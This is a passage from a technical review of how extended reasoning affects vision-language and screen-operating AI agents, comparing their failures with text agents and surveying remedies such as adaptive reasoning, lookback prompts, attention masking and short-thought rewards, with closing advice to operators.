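### Whether the feedback states the error

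When a software test fails, it usually prints a message describing the failure. But after a mistaken click, the next screenshot may look normal, so the agent has to work out from the image that something is wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested how much such messages help. Their environments normally return a short text after each action, for example that a move ran into a wall. When they removed this text from four tasks and left only the pictures, the average success rate fell for all four models they tested. Some of the drop may reflect lost information rather than weak vision. An agent could in principle infer a blocked move from an unchanged picture, but the removed text also included warnings about badly formatted commands, and an agent can't tell from an unchanged picture whether it hit a wall or mistyped the command.

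This fits the robot vacuum puzzle, where Kimi K3 reconsidered its belief after a banner stated the failure in words. But both kinds of agent sometimes ignore even plain messages. Some agents in *VisGym* kept moving into a wall after receiving text feedback about the collision, and the coding agent that could not find a file quit despite having a clear error message.

### How easily a claim can be checked

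A coding agent can run a function to check exactly what it returns, but a screenshot agent checking whether a switch is on usually has to look again with the same encoder that may have misread it the first time. Similarly, in the planted-sentence experiments, models rejected a false claim more often when the contrary evidence was text.

When Wang and colleagues gave models an image of the solved puzzle at the start, the models sometimes improved greatly but sometimes did worse than without it. The researchers attribute the worse results to models misidentifying the goal image.

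If a model uses extra reasoning to check its work, that reasoning should help most where checking is easy. The results from Kelly and colleagues fit this prediction. They wrote their questions in groups of four close variants and sampled six answers to each question. Their main score estimates how often a model would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each. If c of the six answers to a question are right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is

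C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This gives 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. Multiplying the results for the four variants gives the score for the group. One wrong answer out of 24 thus cuts a group's score from 1 to 1/3, so the score makes small differences in accuracy look large.

The table gives this score, in percent, at the lowest and highest reasoning effort that each model ran with in the main comparison.

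| Model | Mathematics and algorithms, low | High | Spatial, low | High | Vision, low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2 | 98.3 | 72.3 | 90.1 | 83.7 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57.2 | 96.0 | 62.3 | 85.6 | 84.3 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1 | 97.5 | 67.9 | 73.1 | 66.8 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 85.5 | 93.3 | 50.4 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 47.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 53.8 | 74.3 | 58.3 | 62.4 |
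| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.9 | 85.3 | 22.1 | 56.8 | 35.9 | 55.7 |

High effort raised scores by an average of 23 points across all 18 models in mathematics and algorithms, where most questions are text, but by only 4 points in vision. Vision scores fell for eight models. Most of these drops were small, and even Gemini 4 Hydrogen's 14-point drop amounts to about seven of the 51 groups of vision questions.

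Extra reasoning usually helped little on vision and seldom did much harm, but having no reasoning was worse. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 14.9% on vision with no thinking, 30.5% with about 1,000 thinking tokens per question, and 29.2% with about 3,500.

The text and vision sets contain different questions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the format. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. For vision, this may have selected questions about details that models can't see however long they think. High effort raised scores on the spatial questions, many of which also use images, by 15 points on average, which fits the pattern in the still-image tests.

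### How failure looks from outside

Cuadron and colleagues describe three patterns of overthinking in coding agents: the agent plans and never acts, issues several commands at once, or quits after one error. Someone reading the agent's log can often spot these patterns without knowing the right solution.

In *VisGym*, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label failed attempts and found four common patterns. The models repeated the same action, lost track of the task's state, stopped before reaching the goal, or failed to use what the image showed. The first three could also occur in a text-only agent, and stopping early closely resembles premature disengagement.

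Failure to use the image is harder to spot. A screenshot agent that defends a misreading may take a screenshot, describe it in detail, choose an action that fits the description and wait for the result. The log looks orderly, and a reader would notice the misreading only by comparing the log with the screenshot. A score based only on whether the agent interacts with its environment would miss this failure.

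Some of the difference comes from the tasks rather than the images. A coding agent can usually rerun a test, so acting early is an easy way to correct a false belief. On TuringSpace, agents had only one chance to submit an answer. A text agent that could send only one email would face the same problem.

### Failure types in text and images

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, provide the broadest comparison of errors in the two formats. They collected 15,282 reasoning traces from 15 open-weight models on three benchmarks with images and three without. GPT-4o then marked which failures occurred in each trace. The main types include:

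- *Visual hallucination*, where the model describes something that is not in the image.
- *Visual neglect*, where it fails to use what the image shows.
- *Context misreading*, where a text model misreads the question or passage.
- *Post-hoc rationalisation*, where the model builds its reasoning backwards from an answer.

The table gives the percentage of traces with each failure, first for thinking models and then for the comparison models, most of which are instruct variants.

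| Benchmark | Logical failure | Post-hoc rationalisation | Visual hallucination | Visual neglect | Context misreading | Factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualPuzzles (images) | 77.6 / 72.7 | 79.1 / 61.2 | 37.1 / 24.1 | 55.3 / 57.0 | – | – |
| MathVista (images) | 31.9 / 55.3 | 35.1 / 48.7 | 14.8 / 11.2 | 20.0 / 36.6 | – | – |
| MMMU (images) | 44.6 / 53.1 | 47.9 / 51.7 | 20.8 / 17.9 | 30.6 / 43.5 | – | – |
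| LogiQA2 (text) | 39.7 / 44.4 | 33.1 / 34.8 | – | – | 32.8 / 39.8 | 7.1 / 9.8 |
| MATH-500 (text) | 28.6 / 29.1 | 22.9 / 14.2 | – | – | 19.8 / 22.9 | 16.7 / 24.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (text) | 51.1 / 41.4 | 40.0 / 23.2 | – | – | 41.9 / 41.0 | 26.1 / 29.7 |

Thinking models neglected the image less often but hallucinated more often on all three image benchmarks. The increase in hallucination might come from longer traces, which have more chances to include an invented detail, but they also have more chances to include a factual error, and factual errors on text became less common with thinking. This hints that extra reasoning is more likely to add false statements about images than false statements of fact.

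The evidence from this comparison is only suggestive. The text and image benchmarks test different skills, and most of the models differ as well. GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labelled each trace, which may have made it more likely to report failures in traces with wrong answers. The main checks on its labels covered only text traces.

Post-hoc rationalisation and logical failures occur with both images and text, at rates that vary more between benchmarks than between the two formats. Thinking models also recover from errors in both. Among traces with at least one failure, they reached the right answer 23.0% of the time on VisualPuzzles, compared with 8.4% for instruct models. On MATH-500, the rates were 40.8% and 17.8%. The pattern reversed on LogiQA2, a test of logical arguments in text, where thinking models recovered 11.1% of the time and instruct models 24.5%. Thinking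 models were also less accurate overall on LogiQA2, so thinking can lead to worse results on text too.

Text-only models make other mistakes similar to those of screenshot agents. Kelly and colleagues found 132 failures in which a model made an error in carrying out a simple text procedure, mostly in the smallest models. In 42 of these failures, the model worked out the correct result but then wrote a different final answer, which is similar to an execution gap. In 8% of all wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise. Qwen3.8-Max made a similar mistake when it relied on a remembered rule about stacked toys instead of the picture.

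A combination of three problems seems specific to images. The agent's first reading is unreliable, it has to read feedback in the same unreliable way, and it has no exact way to check a claim. The disadvantage is probably much smaller when a screen shows its contents in clear text, and a text-only agent has some of the same disadvantage when it has to interpret an ASCII drawing.

### The comparison nobody has made

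To find out whether images make overthinking worse, researchers would have to vary both the format and the amount of thinking on the same interactive tasks, with the same model. If A is the success rate, the quantity of interest is

D = (A_text,on − A_text,off) − (A_image,on − A_image,off)

where "on" and "off" refer to thinking. A positive D would mean that thinking helps more, or hurts less, when the agent receives text. Wang and colleagues and *LiveCraft* varied the format but not the thinking. Kelly and colleagues varied the thinking, but on different questions for text and vision, and without any interaction.

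The AndroidWorld runs come closest, because they included both marked screenshots and accessibility trees, each with thinking on and off, but with 116 tasks most of the effects were too small to compare across formats. A better test looks feasible because *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) already pairs screenshots with text descriptions of the same states in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. Running a model on these pairs with thinking on and off would measure D directly. Examining the failed attempts would show whether thinking led the agent to abandon correct readings more often when it had only the screenshot.

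## Trials of remedies

A remedy can also test an explanation. If long reasoning causes the errors, shortening the reasoning should help. If the model stops attending to the image, restoring its attention should help, and if it relies too much on its own text, hiding that text should help. Most trials so far used small open-weight models and still images, so the gains may not carry over to large agents working on live screens.

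### Letting the model skip reasoning

Huang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, trained instruct versions of Qwen3-VL to choose between three formats. The model can describe the image, reason and answer; it can describe and answer; or it can just answer. It first learned the formats from 11,000 questions, then learned when to use each through a version of GRPO on 44,000 questions. The reward for a response is

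r = s · (c + d)

where c is 1 + f for a correct answer and −f for a wrong one. The bonus f is largest for a direct answer and smallest for the full format. The term d rewards formats that are rare among the sampled responses and fades to zero during training, and s shrinks the total once a response exceeds a length limit.

Ignoring s and d, a format that gives the right answer with probability p earns on average

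p(1 + f) − (1 − p)f = p + f(2p − 1)

The bonus therefore favours a short format only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. If f is 0.2 for a direct answer and 0 for the full format, and full reasoning would be right 90% of the time, answering directly earns a higher average reward once its accuracy passes about 79%. Training this way trades some accuracy on easy questions for speed.

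On seven benchmarks, the trained models wrote 60% to 93% fewer tokens than the thinking variants of Qwen3-VL, and accuracy changed by −2.7 to +6.6 points. Among the 4B models, the instruct variant averaged 54.4% accuracy, the thinking variant 59.3% and the adaptive model 60.4%.

Some of this benefit does not require routing. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, the ordinary 4B instruct model beat the thinking variant by 84.8% to 81.3% with less than a tenth of the tokens. Routing matters more on mathematics. On MathVista, the adaptive model scored 43.1%, compared with 45.8% for the thinking variant and 37.9% for the instruct variant. Cutting most of the text changed accuracy little, which suggests that most of the extra reasoning was unnecessary rather than harmful.

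### Abandoning a stalled thought

Small models often fail because their reasoning never ends. The method that Tan and colleagues propose, YOTO, answers first and thinks at most once:

1. The model gives up to four direct answers. A small classifier reads the model's internal state and estimates the probability that each one is right. The method adds up the estimates for matching answers and accepts an answer whose total reaches 2. Each estimate is below 1, so this takes at least three matching answers.
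2. If no answer reaches 2, the model thinks once. Another classifier checks the reasoning at intervals and stops it if the estimated chance of a finished, correct answer falls below 11.8%. A thought that finishes gets one vote.
3. If the thought fails, the model gives up to four more direct answers, and the answer with the highest total wins.

Tan and colleagues also show that stopping is better when the chance of success is below F / (S + F), where S is the loss from abandoning a thought that would have succeeded and F is the loss from continuing one that fails. A threshold of 11.8% therefore makes sense if S is about 7.5 times F.

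The table gives accuracy on MathVision, in percent, for three sizes of Qwen3.5.

| Method | 0.8B | 2B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 14.0 | 40.1 | 68.3 |
| One direct answer, cut off if it loops | 23.1 | 46.4 | 66.7 |
| Majority vote of eight direct answers | 27.7 | 54.5 | 71.3 |
| YOTO without the thought | 29.0 | 55.4 | 72.3 |
| YOTO | 30.7 | 57.3 | 73.7 |

With the 2B model, YOTO gained 17.2 points over thinking, and 15.3 of those points remained when it never let the model think, so most of the improvement came from combining several direct answers. YOTO also used 1.6 to 2.4 times as many tokens as thinking. When Tan and colleagues limited it to as many tokens as thinking used, the gains were 15.3, 12.9 and 2.9 points, from the smallest model to the largest.

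Thinking mattered much more in InternVL3.5-4B, whose direct answers are weak. In that model, the thought raised YOTO's accuracy from 38.7% to 50.1%, about the same as with ordinary thinking (49.9%).

Abandoning a failing thought also worked better than forcing an answer from it. With the 0.8B model, the full method scored 30.7%, and a version that forced an answer scored 25.0%. About a tenth of the thoughts that YOTO stopped would have ended correctly. These results fit the view that small models get stuck, but they are weaker evidence about a model that finishes its reasoning and reaches a confident answer from a misreading. Voting can't correct an error that every sample shares. If the encoder makes a dark wall look like an open passage, eight direct answers may all treat it as a passage.

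### Looking again at the right moment

Some reasoning drifts away from the image without getting stuck. Bi and colleagues try to detect this drift and send the model back to the image, without retraining it. They first take finished traces and calculate each token's perplexity (one divided by the probability the model gave it) with the real image, with an image of random noise and with no image. A token with a probability of 50% given the real image and 10% given noise has perplexities of 2 and 10. The difference, −8, means that the image's content made the token much easier to predict.

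From these measurements they compile two lists of phrases. Pause phrases come from places where having any image affects the prediction but the image's content hardly matters. This list also includes hesitations such as "hmm" and "wait". Lookback phrases come from places in correct traces where the image's content helps most.

When a program detects a pause phrase in the model's reasoning about a new question, it adds a lookback phrase, such as "Looking back at the image", and the model continues from there. The program waits a set number of tokens before adding another, and it stops once the final answer begins. In an optional extension, the model writes several short continuations, and the program keeps the one that the real image helped most.

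Lookback raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL's thinking variants on MMMU from 67.0% to 69.7% at 4B, from 70.3% to 73.0% at 8B and from 75.3% to 81.7% at 32B. It also cut their token use by about 34% to 43%. Shorter reasoning alone doesn't explain the gain, since an early-exit method called DEER cut the 4B model's tokens by 60% but lowered its accuracy to 53.3%.

The phrases came from the same MMMU questions used for the test, which may have inflated the results. But accuracy also rose by 1.2 to 5.2 points on five other benchmarks, so the method seems to generalise.

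The evidence that timing matters is mixed. Bi and colleagues also inserted lookback phrases at regular intervals, using five settings. With Qwen3-VL, all five settings scored lower (51.1% to 59.1%) than inserting nothing (59.3%), while the guided method scored 61.6%. With InternVL3.5, however, one regular setting scored 60.4%, higher than both the guided method (59.2%) and no insertion (57.8%). These figures may cover only one MMMU subject, design, because the Qwen scores of 59.3% and 61.6% match the 4B model's results for that subject.

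A different approach lets the model take a second look at the image by generating visual tokens as it reasons. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to produce these tokens, which are compressed codes for views such as an enlarged crop of the image. Training rewarded the model for using visual tokens on visual questions and words on reasoning questions. The model also learned to prefer short reasoning on questions it usually got right.

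This reduced computation more than it improved accuracy. The model averaged 63.9% on eight benchmarks, compared with 62.9% for a version trained from the same starting point with ordinary GRPO. On high-resolution images, it ran 3.6 times as fast as a model that called real cropping tools. Removing the reward for choosing between visual tokens and words changed average accuracy by only 0.1 points but made reasoning 31% to 41% longer.

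The content of the second look also mattered surprisingly little. When Chen and colleagues replaced the visual tokens with meaningless ones in the first stage of training, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on visual tasks and 1.1 points on reasoning tasks. If the visual tokens mainly helped the model see fine detail, accuracy should have fallen more on the visual tasks.

### Prompting a check

Adding a sentence to prompt the model to check the image takes much less compute than training. In the planted-sentence experiments, Lyu and colleagues added "Let me check this condition against the image" right after the false sentence. On photographs, recovery rose by 2.0 to 15.1 points in all ten models, although the rise in three of them was small enough to be due to chance.

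Results on charts and mathematics were less consistent. On charts, recovery rose by 29.5 points for ERNIE-4.5-VL but fell by 14.5 for Qwen3.6-35B. When the planted sentence was true, adding the cue lowered Qwen3.6-35B's accuracy on chart questions from 100% to 79.6%. In one example, the cue distracted the model from its task, and it checked the true sentence against the chart and answered "True" instead of calculating the difference that the question asked for.

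Whether the cue is worth using depends on how often the preceding statement is false. If the cue gains G points after false statements and loses H points after true ones, it helps overall only when

share of false statements > H / (G + H)

For InternVL3.5-8B, the break-even share is about 7% on photographs, where the cue gained 15.1 points and lost 1.2, and 29% on charts, where it gained 25.4 and lost 10.4. Both figures are probably somewhat high, because a model would also miss a few questions on a rerun without the cue. Still, most statements in an ordinary trace may well be true, so adding a cue after every one could do more harm than good.

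Boosting attention to the image barely changed recovery, whether the method doubled the attention scores of image tokens in the middle layers or raised them more at steps that seemed risky. In a test that presented the false sentence as a condition of the problem, a stronger version that also lowered the scores of text tokens reduced recovery by 5.9 points in InternVL3.5-8B and 12.0 points in MiMo-VL-7B, and many more responses never finished.

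### Hiding the old reasoning

Fan and colleagues restrict access to the model's earlier text without changing the image. Their Fresh-State Attention Firewall adds a new user message with an instruction to answer again from the current image, then adds a mask M to the attention scores. M is −∞ where a token in the new turn would attend to a token in the old reasoning, and 0 everywhere else. Softmax turns a score of −∞ into a weight of zero, so tokens in the new turn cannot attend to the old reasoning.

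The mask also applies to the new user message, because its tokens could otherwise carry information from the old reasoning into the answer.

In tests where the image changed after the model had reasoned about it, the firewall raised the share of answers matching the new image from 35.3% to 53.6%, averaged over five Qwen models. The share matching the old image fell from 39.2% to 3.7%. A version that only prompted the model to look again gave no reliable gain in correct answers. These results strongly support the idea that models rely too much on their earlier text.

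But the share of responses that matched neither image rose from 25.5% to 42.7%, so nearly half of the old answers that disappeared were replaced by some other failure. The test included only image pairs that the model had solved when it saw each image without earlier reasoning. A new conversation containing just the image and the question would probably have done better than the firewall, and it doesn't require access to the model's internals. However, the model would also lose any useful work in the old conversation.

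### Training a model to check

Training can teach a model to check its reasoning against the image, whereas prompts rely on the model already being able to do so. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on examples in which the reasoning starts with a false sentence, compares it with the image and reaches the correct answer. They excluded the false sentence from the training objective, so the models did not learn to write false statements.

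A fine-tuned model might improve just because it has practised that kind of question. To allow for this, Lyu and colleagues trained a control version of each model on the same questions, but with reasoning that started from a true sentence. They then tested both versions on other questions. The table gives recovery after a false sentence, in percent.

| Version | InternVL3.5-8B | MiMo-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
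| Before training | 61.1 | 70.3 |
| Control training | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| Recovery training | 88.4 | 85.2 |

The recovery versions beat the controls by 18.8 and 26.3 points, partly because the controls more often reached the length limit before finishing. This happened to the controls on 135 and 230 of the 750 questions, compared with 42 and 96 for the recovery versions. Among finished responses to all the questions, the recovery versions still led by 11 and 14 points, although comparing only finished responses could introduce bias.

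The training also worked on a phrasing the models had not practised. When the false sentence began with "Looking at the image", recovery rose from 43.8% to 87.3% in InternVL3.5-8B and from 54.8% to 82.8% in MiMo-VL-7B. The models still answered at least 93% of questions correctly when the opening sentence was true, so they hadn't simply learned to reject it. Both models apparently had enough visual ability to check the claims but often didn't use it before the training. It is unclear whether they would also catch their own mistakes in the middle of a long trace, because the training and the test both put the error at the start.

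Tian and colleagues also used training, in their case to counter visual forgetting. Their method, Vision-Anchored Policy Optimization, rewards a model for correctly judging claims about the image while it reasons. The resulting 7B model relied more on visual information and set records on several benchmarks.

### Two remedies tried on screens

Most of the methods so far answer questions about pictures, but Lian, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *UI-AGILE*, trained models to operate software. When the task is only to find an element on the screen, they reward reasoning of moderate length:

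thinking reward = hit · (length reward + bonus)

Here, hit is 1 if the click lands on the target and 0 if it misses, and the bonus is for a complete thought, for example one that ends with proper punctuation. The length reward is 1 for thoughts of about 120 to 200 characters, roughly one or two sentences. It falls smoothly to 0 at 50 and 300 characters, so a thought of 85 or 250 characters gets 0.5. For other actions, thoughts can be any length.

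Lian and colleagues compared this strategy with no thinking and with unrestricted thinking in a 3B model. Grounding was best with no thinking, slightly worse with short thoughts and worst with unrestricted ones. On AndroidControl, which also requires choosing the action, the version without thinking did much worse than the other two, which performed about equally. Training with unrestricted thinking took 1.7 times as long as training with short thoughts.

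This is better evidence that long thinking harms grounding than the comparison between GUI-G1 and InfiGUI-R1, because those two models differed in many other ways. It also fits the small peak at a low budget in the GLM-4.6V test, though that peak may be due to chance. A developer could reasonably limit thinking when the agent only has to find a named button, and allow more when it has to decide what to do.

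Showing the model a smaller part of the screen also improved accuracy. When Lian and colleagues cropped high-resolution screenshots to a 1024 by 1024 area around the target, UGround-V1-7B, another grounding model, improved from 31.6% to 56.0%. This cropping requires the target's location, which an agent doesn't have in practice. Lian and colleagues therefore split each screenshot into four overlapping parts, had the grounding model predict a target in each, and used another model to choose among the four candidates. This raised ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy from 24.5% to 33.3% for the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 44.0% to 48.7% for UI-AGILE-7B. With this method, running the whole benchmark on UI-AGILE-7B took 39 minutes instead of 30.

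The largest gain on screen tasks came from training a model on examples that contained no reasoning. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 55,000 solved TuringSpace runs, each showing the screenshots and the correct clicks and drags. The resulting model, TuringSpace-9B, solved 33.1% of the benchmark puzzles, up from 1.6% before fine-tuning and slightly above Kimi K3's 32.0%.

This result doesn't show that thinking was the problem. The original model solved 1.6% of the puzzles with thinking off and 2.4% with it on, so the gain must have come from training. The model practised new versions of the same 125 puzzles it would face in the test, with different objects and layouts. Showing that thinking was to blame would require training a second copy on the same runs with accurate reasoning added, and finding that it did worse.

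The training taught the model more than how to solve these puzzles. The model also improved on all seven outside benchmarks, including by 9.9 points on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial questions about indoor videos. Ding and colleagues left the vision encoder unchanged, so the original model's encoder must already have been passing on useful visual information that the language model hadn't learned to use.

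### What an operator can do now

No single effort setting is best for every agent, so anyone running an agent should compare settings on their own tasks, keeping the model, prompt and output format the same. Running one setting twice shows how many outcomes change by chance.

Counting gains and losses separately is better than comparing averages. Suppose higher effort solves 10 more tasks overall. If that comes from 15 gains and 5 losses, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. With 20 gains and 10 losses, the figure is about 10%. Some losses are also expensive, so an agent that fills in more forms correctly but occasionally pays the wrong supplier may be worse overall.

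Before an action that is hard to undo, the operator can have a program check the agent's reading of any value the action depends on. The program should preferably get the value from the accessibility tree or the application's own data. If only the screenshot is available, a fresh model call can read an enlarged crop without seeing the agent's reasoning. The request should not suggest the answer; "What amount is in this box?" is a suitable wording. If the two readings disagree, the agent should stop and ask a person. Asking the agent to reconsider in the same conversation is a weak check, because its earlier reasoning may influence the answer.
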